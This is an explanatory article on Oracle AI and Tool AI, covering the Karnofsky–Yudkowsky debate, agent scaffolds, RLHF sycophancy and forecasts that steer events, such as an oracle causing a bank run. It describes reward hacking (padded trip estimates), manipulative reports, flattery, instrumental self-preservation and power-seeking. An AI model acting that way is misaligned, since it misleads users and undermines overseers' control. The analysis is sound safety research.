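# Oracle AI and Tool AI: can thinking be separated from acting?

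## What Oracle AI and Tool AI are

Oracle AI and Tool AI are two proposals for getting the benefits of a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) without letting it act on the world. An Oracle AI would only answer questions. A Tool AI would work out options and display them, and people would decide whether to carry any of them out. Researchers set out both ideas in detail in 2011 and 2012, thinking of machines that might outthink any human adviser. Both proposals assume that an AI can do the thinking behind a decision without carrying it out.

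A route planner illustrates the difference. The software uses a map and traffic data to score possible routes between two addresses. One version displays the best-scoring route on a phone. Another takes a typed question about how long the trip to the airport will take at five o'clock and returns a number of minutes. A third controls a car's steering, brakes and motor to drive the route. All three may score routes in the same way, but only the third acts on the result without a person deciding anything.

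The driving version is the natural candidate for an agent, meaning a system that chooses its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to cause. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) made this idea testable by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it will change the price when it learns that customers have become more sensitive to it. A rock that blocks a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

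Suppose drivers started turning left whenever the screen showed right. A planner that only scores roads would keep displaying the same route, because its calculation doesn't include how drivers respond to the display. A planner that chose its display to get people to the airport early would start showing mirror-image directions once it had data on the new habit. In ordinary use, the two planners might be impossible to tell apart.

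The test gives an odd result for finished machines. A thermostat fails by itself, because it would keep switching as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built a different thermostat for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process pass when considered together. Kenton and colleagues recommend including the design process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, since simple agents often get their direction from whatever made them. Other definitions of an agent are much looser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collected seven from computer science. One, from a well-known textbook, includes anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors. By that definition, even the planner with a screen comes close to being an agent, and some of the disagreement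 over oracles and tools is about definitions.

The usual definition of an oracle, from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions." This limits how the AI can act, but not how it works internally. In his later book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, allowed that an oracle could be an agent that can act only through its answers, or could have nothing agent-like about it, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the book. A pocket calculator is already an oracle with superhuman ability in a narrow field.

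A tool calculates and displays options, and leaves people to carry them out. In his May 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky added the stronger condition that no overall goal should drive the software. He complained that writers on Oracle AI pictured an agent "trapped in a box" that humans hoped to restrain by force, whereas a tool would have no motivations to restrain. The version of the route planner that answers questions is therefore an oracle however it works inside, but it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense only if it does not choose its answers based on what they will make the driver do.

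Bostrom named two further types. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, like a car that drives to the airport, parks and waits. A sovereign pursues open-ended aims on its own, such as running a city's traffic for years to reduce the hours lost in jams. An AI that did an ordinary office job on its own initiative would also be a sovereign. Bostrom saw only a fine line between genies and sovereigns, and he noted that each type could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle is driving a car if someone asks it ten times a second how far to turn the wheel and wires its answers to the steering column. He also doubted that the types have an obvious order of safety, partly because a system that obeys one person is only as safe as that person.

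### Where the two ideas come from

LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate, credits the name "Oracle AI" to Bostrom. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined ways to control such a system and sorted most of them into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do or find out, and its simplest form is physically confining the computer. Motivational control shapes the system's goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

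The tool idea grew out of a conversation recorded in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Holden Karnofsky worked at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was looking into the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He suggested that a computer able to work out the consequences of different actions could simply report them. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, answered that the working-out would itself have to be safe, since a powerful enough system might turn the planet into computing hardware to get its answer or to check it. In the emails that followed, Karnofsky offered Google Maps as his model. It gives directions and lets the user change the destination or ask for a certain road, but it does not drive the car unless somebody connects the two. Tallinn thought that making such a connection would be all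 too easy, because a trivial program could put questions to the oracle and execute the replies. Karnofsky's 2012 essay made the tool a central part of his case against the institute, which in his view took it for granted that advanced AI would be an agent.

### Four meanings of "does not act"

Karnofsky and Tallinn were partly talking about different things. Karnofsky had in mind a program with no instruction to execute anything, and Tallinn was worried about what such a program might do to the world while it calculated. People who say that a system does not act may mean any of the following:

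- It has few affordances. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as showing text, running code or moving money.
- It has no goals, in that it does not favour some outcomes in the world over others.
- It produces nothing until somebody asks.
- It has no large effect on the world.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others, as a few simple cases show.

| System | Few affordances | No goals | Waits to be asked | Small effect |
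|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner on one phone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same planner on most phones in a city | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Chess engine that prints its move on request | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Program that reads research papers and keeps turning out science books | yes | yes | no | depends on the readers |
| Program that enters random commands on a networked computer | no | yes | no | unpredictable |
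| Genie in charge of a factory | no | no | yes | no |

The book-writing program comes from *Superintelligence 15*, which uses the term "autonomous tools" for programs that run without supervision but do not steer towards any result. The genie is the reverse case. It is completely passive between commands, but we cannot infer from this what it may do once it receives one.

The most relevant case for oracles is a route planner on most of a city's phones. It only draws lines on screens, but if it sends half the drivers down one side street, the street jams. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this a "mediated" environment, in which a system influences the world only through people who interpret its output and decide what to do. Another example is a financial program that recommends trades but cannot make them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system's efficacy, meaning its power to change things, from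 0 to 5. A system with slight influence over physical objects gets a 3, and so does one with substantial influence that works entirely through people. Only a system that can observe and do nothing else gets a 0. They describe the numbers as rules of thumb, but an oracle that anybody listens to must score above 0.

More recently, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the research organisation LawZero is building to be highly intelligent without being an agent. The paper treats agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A weighing scale's affordances are limited to displaying weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Intelligence here means the ability to learn,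 remember and draw inferences. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and removing any one should reduce the danger substantially.

They support this with two extreme cases. A brilliant system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Real designs fall short of both extremes, since an oracle always keeps the affordance of showing words to a reader, and the program that enters random commands may delete somebody's files without preferring anything. The scheme also doesn't separately account for how often a system speaks or how many people follow its advice. It does show that the oracle gives up nearly all affordances and Karnofsky's tool gives up goals as well, while both keep the intelligence that people want the system for.

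### Where goals come from in training

Whether a modern AI system has goals depends largely on how developers train it, because they do not usually program goals into it directly. Two training methods matter most here.

In supervised prediction, the developer collects past cases with known results, say a million finished car trips and how long each took. The model gives a probability to each possible result, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of what actually happened. The usual score is the log likelihood, the sum over all cases of the logarithm of that probability. A model trained this way is called a predictor. Language models start out as predictors of the next word in a text, and Fornasiere and colleagues do not regard such a model as goal-directed with respect to the text it learned from. But a small change to the score can introduce a preference.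 Suppose the developer counts every traffic jam double. If the true chance of a jam is *p*, the model with the best score reports 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so it overstates an even chance as two in three because of the scoring, not the evidence.

Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward based on what happens as a result of its output. The reward strengthens or weakens the model's tendency to produce such outputs again. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which defines the problem as learning from interaction which action to take in which situation to maximise the reward. For example, a route planner might earn a point whenever a driver arrives within the promised time. Training will favour faster routes, but it will also favour promising fifty minutes for a thirty-five-minute trip, because that earns the point too. This can happen even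 if no programmer thought of padding the estimates. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a similar real case in which a simulated gardener, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

A predictor can also acquire goals after its initial training. Fornasiere and colleagues list reinforcement learning as one route. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses, is another. So is a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and connects its outputs to tools. Even without these, a model that continues human writing will often imitate someone pursuing a goal, because people with goals wrote the text.

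### Why a system that does not act is attractive

An AI's goal does not have to be bad to be dangerous. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, most capable agents would seek certain things because they help with almost any goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the usual list: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Its example is an agent that cares only about calculating the digits of π. This agent would still have reason to acquire computers without limit and to remove anything that might interrupt the calculation. Similarly, a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach its destination cannot do so if someone switches it off, so staying on is useful to it even though nobody made survival a goal.

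If the thesis holds, giving a powerful agent a harmless-sounding task is not enough to make it safe. An oracle would have almost no means of gathering resources, and a tool would have no goal for the resources to serve. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, adds a political argument for oracles. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build their own values into an AI that acted freely, and they would never agree on the result. They could all agree that a safe oracle stays where it is and answers accurately. This specification is far shorter than one for an AI that acts freely, but the paper warns that an oracle could still do harm by persuading its users.

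The strength of this appeal depends on how strong the thesis is, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have run several claims together. They claim that power would help with many goals, that intelligent agents will pursue it, and, much more strongly, that these agents will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him with many things he wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He finds that the leading arguments do not establish the last claim. If he is right, an agent with a reasonable mixture of goals might be acceptable, and the case for giving up agents altogether is weaker. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, since one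 often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed the oracle for machines of roughly that strength.

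## Separating calculation from execution

Karnofsky's case for Tool AI rests on how programmers structure software. A planning program first calculates which action would score best on some measure, given its data. An agent's second step is to carry out that action, while a tool's is to summarise the calculation for the user, including the best action, its likely effects along the way and the other options that scored well. This part of Karnofsky's 2012 essay also appears separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In it, he argued that programmers can set the second step to "report" wherever they can separate it from the first, and that nearly all software of the time allowed this. One of his examples was Watson, a program that spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could also simply list its top candidates with a score beside each.

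The setting matters most when the calculation produces something terrible. *Tools versus agents*, a post about the essay, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out the first plan if it gave that plan the higher score, whereas a tool would print both plans, and someone could reject the first.

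### Karnofsky's program

The 2011 emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn contain a sketch of such a tool in code. With simpler names, it looks like this:

```
score = make_scoring_rule(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value = score(outcome)
    if value > best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
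```

Suppose a driver wants to reach the airport quickly without paying tolls.

- `make_scoring_rule` turns this request into a formula that gives fast routes a high number and toll roads a very low one. Karnofsky assumed that it would understand a speaker about as well as a person does.
- The `for` line goes through the possible actions one at a time. Here they are routes, and the list is fixed in advance.
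- `predict` estimates what would happen if the driver took a route, say 41 minutes and no toll. The data is fixed too, so the program does not go looking for more.
- `score` converts the prediction into a single number.
- The `if` lines keep the route if it beats the best one so far. When the loop ends, `best_action` holds the winner.
- `report` displays the winner through something like the Google Maps screen, which breaks the plan into parts and shows predictions for different times and assumptions.

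The program finds the action *a* that maximises *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *D* is the data, *f* makes the prediction and *U* scores it. A programmer can turn the tool into an agent by replacing `report` with `execute`, without changing any other line.

Karnofsky thought `predict` was the only function that would need to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He thought the finished program would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the program itself.

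Tallinn worried about `predict`, which he called a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. He proposed that anyone who thinks an oracle design is safe should ask it something extremely hard, such as whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and then explain what stops the machine from causing damage while it works on the answer. Karnofsky replied that a computer has to be able to estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, since otherwise it could not compare several actions. People do this whenever they think before acting. His reply is convincing for a formula that runs on fixed data and fixed hardware, which is how he had specified `predict`, but less convincing for a system that has to plan its own research to make the prediction. His 2012 essay partly covered this case by suggesting that a tool that needed more data could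 print a recommendation to collect it, or use a small set of preset queries that its programmers considered safe.

### Yudkowsky's four missing parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered the essay in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He said the sketch had four "magical" components, meaning that nobody had yet said how they worked: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a good plan without trying every option, and explaining the result.

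Understanding what a user wants is difficult because a request leaves out most of what the user cares about. In the comments under his reply, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that does not know that music is valuable might not mention the loss. Listing every effect would not solve this, because any action has too many effects for anyone to read through.

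The argument about modelling the world centred on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. AIXI predicts its next sensory input by combining a huge number of possible programs. Each program may represent the world in its own way, as atoms, quantum fields or something no human has thought of. Nothing inside AIXI is labelled "road" or "patient", so there is nothing for a scoring rule about roads or patients to apply to. Karnofsky answered that he would not understand a raw record of Google Maps' calculations either, but he can get the information he needs from its route display.

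The search is harder than the `for` line suggests. Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner might use A*, which explores promising roads first, using an estimate of the remaining distance. A faster variant, weighted A*, inflates that estimate and guarantees only that the chosen route is within a known factor of the best. If the factor is 1.5 and the best route takes 40 minutes, the planner may return one that takes an hour. There is no such guarantee for open-ended problems, so the answer depends on which plans the search finds easily, as well as on the scoring rule. In Yudkowsky's example, anyone can check whether a sequence of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but computer scientists needed about thirty years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that could do better would have to invent algorithms and write its own code.

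His argument about `report` matters most for separating calculation from execution. The chess computer Deep Blue can tell a player to move a pawn, but its full reason for the move is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A more powerful planner might print a DNA sequence that supposedly makes a cancer-curing protein, and nobody could check the claim by reading the sequence. After a dozen answers like this, users would ask for plans they can understand, and the programmers would add understandability to the score. The program would then have to predict what a reader would believe after reading each possible explanation, and choose the one with the best result.

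At that point `report` contains a second copy of the loop, in which the possible actions are texts and the outcomes are states of the reader's mind. This part of the program is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would choose different words if readers reacted differently.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show what could go wrong. Someone asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program answers that death is near and unavoidable, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The person despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction of an early death was correct. Scoring the program on a different goal only leads to a different failure. A program that aims for good outcomes, whatever the reader believes, may tell lies that lead to them, and one that aims for a happy reader may persuade the reader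 to take drugs.

### A report that ignores its reader

Karnofsky responded in the comments by proposing a fixed `report`. One set routine would print the plan, another would answer follow-up questions, and neither would use a scoring rule.

The disease example is not a problem for this design, because the actions that Karnofsky's program compares are things the user might do, such as taking a certain medicine. The program does not compare sentences to display, so it never looks for one that would drive the user to despair. But a commenter on his essay noticed that the reader's reaction could still affect the score, depending on what `predict` estimates. It could estimate what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program outputs that action. The reader's reaction matters only in the second case, where a plan can score highest because of how people respond to seeing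 it. A programmer can easily enforce the first version in a route planner, but this is probably harder in a system that learned to predict from records of what happened after people received advice.

Most of Yudkowsky's other points still hold. A fixed routine can't make a tree of billions of moves understandable, and it has no way to identify the music collection as worth mentioning. He conceded that a planner might be able to show its thoughts without reasoning about what humans understand, but he thought this would "at the least be hard". His example of an opaque program was the blend of 107 algorithms that won the Netflix Prize, a contest for recommending films. Karnofsky's intuition was that its makers did have good ways to see why it made its recommendations.

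With a fixed report, users can rule out deliberate manipulation but may have to take the plan on trust. A report that adapts to its readers is easier to follow, but its wording depends on how it affects them.

### Sycophancy in language models

Today's chatbots give the adaptive kind of report. Developers commonly refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the answer they prefer from each pair, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Readers' approval therefore shapes how the chatbot words its answers, and one result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much.

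Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 leading models. They collected 11,587 prompts, including general requests for advice, statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than humans did. The Reddit community had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one post whose writer had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was all right. The top human answer explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable"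 and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the online community had blamed them, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. Those who read the flattering reply judged themselves 62% and 43% more "in the right" in the two experiments respectively, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The effects were smaller, with flattered participants judging themselves 25% more in the right and being 10% less willing to repair the relationship. It made no significant difference whether participants were told a reply came from an AI or a person, or whether its tone was warm or neutral.

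These percentages compare two kinds of advice, so part of the gap may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, and some may have apologised later anyway. The finding most relevant to `report` is that participants trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a difference of about 9% in perceived quality and warned that such ratings can feed back into training and make models more sycophantic.

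*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) describes how this could happen. If answers that agree with the user already tend to get better ratings, the second model learns to treat agreement as a mark of quality, and training then amplifies it. An analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic offers some direct support. It found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence is observational and often does not show whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

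A model can be sycophantic without planning how anyone will react during a conversation, since training may simply have given it a habit of agreeing. This is consistent with Karnofsky's claim that there was no reason to expect a tool to deceive people intentionally. But sycophancy shows that a report can mislead people unintentionally, and removing the power to act does nothing to prevent this.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

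On its own, a language model only continues a text. The scaffold that turns it into an agent needs a loop, a memory of what has happened so far, and permission to use tools. It can be very short:

```
notes = user_request + list_of_tools
repeat:
    text = model(notes)
    if text is a final answer: show it and stop
    result = run_tool(text)
    notes = notes + text + result
```

Suppose a user asks for a taxi that will get her to the airport by five o'clock.

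1. The code puts her request into the notes, along with descriptions of two tools. One looks up travel times and the other books taxis.
2. The model continues the text with a sentence of reasoning and a request for the afternoon travel time. So far, this is only writing.
3. The code recognises the request, checks that the tool is allowed, runs the lookup and adds "50 minutes" to the notes.
4. The code calls the model again with the longer notes, and the model writes a booking request for four o'clock.
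5. The code sends this to the taxi company, which has no car free at that time. The refusal goes into the notes.
6. On the next call, the model writes a request for a quarter to four, and the company accepts. The model then writes a final answer, which the code displays before it stops.

The model only continued a text, but the whole system pursued a result and adapted when its first attempt failed. If the lookup had returned 90 minutes, the system would have booked an earlier taxi. `run_tool` corresponds to `execute` in Karnofsky's scheme. If the programmer replaces it with a line that shows the request to the user, the system goes back to making suggestions. The programmer can also do this for only some tools, for example by letting the lookup run freely but asking the user before any booking.

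*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the boundary between the model and the code around it the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division of mind from body. The model contributes knowledge, plans and requests for tools. In a strongly divided system, the code controls which tools exist, what the model can remember, when to retry and when to stop. Developers can therefore log every request, limit the tools and run programs in a sealed-off environment without retraining the model. Because the cut is a property of the running system, it can exist however developers trained the model, including by reinforcement learning.

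The paper argues that the cut is weakening in practice, because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with tools. Decisions that programmers used to write into the code then become habits of the model:

| Function | In a strongly divided system | After much training on tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and planning | model | model |
| Choosing among the available tools | shared | mostly model |
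| Deciding what to remember | code | increasingly model |
| Recovering from errors and stopping | code | increasingly model |
| Permission to run a tool | code | code |

Permission is the only part of the separation that depends on a single line of code. Without `run_tool`, the taxi planner can't book anything, however skilled the model is. But deleting that line removes only the model's affordances. The model keeps any tendency to pursue a result across many steps, and anyone who can call it from their own program can write the loop again. Deleting the line also doesn't change how training shaped the model's answers. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* adds a problem for safety testing. A model may seem weak because the code around it is poor, and a small fix to that code can then unlock large capability gains that the tests did not reveal.

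### What became of the 2012 predictions

Karnofsky expected tools to be the default form of advanced AI. This described the first widely used chatbots well, since they answered questions and left any action to people. Commenters on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a post from April 2023, credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI. One also thought that the writer Gwern, who had predicted that economic value would favour agents, was ultimately proving right, because developers were already turning these models into agents as fast as they could. By 2026, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treated a language model in a loop with tools as the baseline design.

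Karnofsky overestimated how hard and unattractive this step would be. In 2011 he told Tallinn that connecting a tool to something that carries out its plans was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". The scaffold above has six lines, and companies sell products built on the same pattern. Tallinn had called the connection trivial, and Yudkowsky had pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mixture this way, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

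Yudkowsky was right that `report` would be a hard part of the problem, as sycophancy shows, but understanding what the user wants turned out to be easier than his reply suggested. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom floods the room because its only instruction is to fill a cauldron. Some commenters in 2023 expected a robot running on a language model to fill the cauldron and stop, because models learn what people usually mean from human writing, without anyone having to write a formula for it. Karnofsky's hope for transparency has held up less well. He pictured a program that would list its options with their scores and let people inspect its reasoning. Language models do write out reasoning, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that it may be a plausible story made up afterwards rather than the process that produced the answer.

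Tallinn understood Karnofsky to be over 99% confident that the first AI to match humans in general would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a different kind of AI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% just because so many things had to be true at once, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. The last prediction has proved the least accurate, since developers routinely build agents out of models that started out answering questions.

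Karnofsky later became less sceptical about the dangers of AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled having guessed that experts had good reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one. After getting to know the field better, he concluded that there was no established group of experts on these risks.

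## Predictions that change what they predict

Chatbots become sycophantic partly because their training rewards them for pleasing readers. Developers can instead reward an oracle only for being right, by comparing its forecasts with what later happens, so its score doesn't have to depend on anyone's approval. But if people act on a forecast, it helps determine what happens. The system can then improve its accuracy by choosing forecasts that make events easier to predict.

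### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability *p* that a bank will fail this month. The logarithmic rule awards ln *p* if the bank fails and ln(1 − *p*) if it survives. Both numbers are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. If the true chance of failure is *q*, the expected score is

*S*(*p*, *q*) = *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

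A scoring rule is proper if no forecast *p* has a higher expected score than the true probability *q*, meaning that *S*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *S*(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*. It is strictly proper if every other forecast scores lower. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models to predict text, is strictly proper. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of −0.611 under this rule. Exaggerating to 90% lowers the score to −0.765, and hedging at 50% lowers it to −0.693. The Brier score, which penalises the squared error, is also strictly proper.

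These results assume that *q* stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made this assumption explicit in 1956. Most later work on scoring rules has kept the assumption.

A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the thing it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term to machine learning in a 2020 paper on models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. When a forecast is performative, the true chance *q* of an event depends on the announced chance *p*, so *q* = *f*(*p*). An announcement is self-consistent if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that it is accurate once people have reacted to it. Such a value is called a fixed point, and at least one exists if *f* has no sudden jumps.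 There is exactly one if any change in *p* changes *f*(*p*) by at most a fixed fraction (below one) of that change.

### An accurate forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's monthly forecast for a bank. When the forecast is a 10% risk of failure, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails 10% of the time. When the forecast is 98%, depositors rush to withdraw their money. The bank has lent most of it out and can't pay everyone, so it fails 98% of the time.

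| Announcement | Chance of failure afterwards | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.10 ln 0.10 + 0.90 ln 0.90 ≈ −0.325 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098 |

Both announcements are accurate, but the second has a better expected score because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. An oracle that picks the announcement with the higher expected score will therefore announce 98% and cause the run. It has no preference about banks or money, and its forecast is honest. It is still an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would announce something else if depositors reacted differently.

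The score is higher for predictable outcomes, whether they are good or bad. If announcing a 1% chance of failure calmed depositors enough that the bank failed only 1% of the time, the announcement's expected score would be −0.056, and the same oracle would save the bank.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank-run example with a formula for the depositors' reaction:

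*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The self-consistent announcements are 10%, 60% and 90%, but none of them gets the best score. Under the logarithmic rule, the best announcement is about 97%, after which the bank fails about 94% of the time. The oracle causes a run and also exaggerates the risk. Exaggerating slightly improves the score because a small error barely lowers it when the forecast is already accurate, while making the bank's failure more certain raises it by more.

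Weak influence can have a similar effect. Suppose each five-point increase in the forecast raises the bank's true chance of failure by one percentage point, and 30% is the only forecast that matches the chance it produces. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is about 23%, although the bank then fails about 29% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a world with a single self-consistent forecast in which a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, about the error from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

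If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. But the rule must penalise mistakes vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case where the forecast's influence stays within a given limit. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but its model has only two outcomes and includes audits.

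A forecaster's record may not reveal the problem. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it calls 60% likely happen 60% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can meet a demanding version of this standard on the outcomes it has influenced and still have the worst possible expected loss.

### How far a forecast can move the world

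In the forum post *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong argued that a self-consistent forecast can be unrelated to what would have happened without it. In his example, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the charity to predict the donation. Whatever amount it names, the donor will write a new cheque for £1 less, with a minimum of zero. The only accurate prediction is then £0. If the donor instead adds £1, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount of the original cheque doesn't affect either result, and an adjustment of one penny would lead to the same results as £1.

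Armstrong accepted that donors rarely behave like this, but worried more about forecasts that give people new ideas. Suppose a company earns $100,000 a year and its owner asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI answers zero, the owner may assume a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the answer correct. If it answers $10 million, the owner may search for the one project that could earn that much, cancel the others and put all the money into it. In his most extreme example, the digits of a huge profit forecast spell out a suggestion to build a superintelligence, and the superintelligence then produces exactly that profit.

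A commenter objected that a simple predictor would not find answers like these, because the past sequences it learns from contain no such tricks. Armstrong agreed that a system that had made ordinary stock forecasts for years was unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one. But people react a little even to ordinary forecasts, and he feared that a system could learn from these reactions which forecasts tend to confirm themselves. Its influence might then grow slowly, without any obvious point at which forecasting turned into manipulation.

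### When training rewards steering

Whether this happens depends a great deal on how the system learns from its results.

If developers train a model only on old records, its forecasts cannot affect the data, so training does not reward it for causing a bank run. It may still cause one by accident when somebody publishes its forecast.

The situation changes if the newspaper publishes each forecast and the developers then adjust the model towards what happened. Ordinary supervised training treats the outcome as a fixed fact the forecast should have matched. For the bank with three self-consistent announcements, an idealised version of this training replaces each forecast with the failure rate that followed it. A model that starts at 30% moves to about 25%, then 20%, then 15%, and eventually settles at 10%. One that starts at 70% moves upwards and settles at 90%. The starting point determines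 whether there is a run, because the training never compares how well the two final forecasts score.

Oesterheld and colleagues regard this kind of training as potentially safer because the predictions end up honest and aren't selected to serve a goal. But readers' reactions can also affect which predictions are selected. If someone tends to do whatever the model predicts, training reinforces the predictions that work best as suggestions, and the person's behaviour becomes more and more regular. In other cases the predictions may never stabilise, for example if people follow a fashion only until it becomes too popular.

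Reinforcement learning on published forecasts is much more likely to produce steering. The model would try different announcements, and training would reinforce those that scored best after people had reacted. With enough trials, this would favour the announcement of 97%, even if no programmer had thought of causing a bank run.

A very capable model might infer from its general knowledge, without any trials, that some forecasts make themselves true. Whether it would then give such forecasts depends on how it generalises from its training. It may not even have to recognise itself as the forecaster. If it has information about a machine that people trust and whose predictions usually come true, it may try to predict that machine's output and give the same answer.

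*Predictors as Agents* argues that a system trained purely for prediction can end up behaving like an agent when its forecasts affect the data it receives. In its example, a model watches an AI laboratory through a camera and learns to predict future images. The researchers use it to predict how a research direction would turn out, so its predictions affect what the camera records next.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

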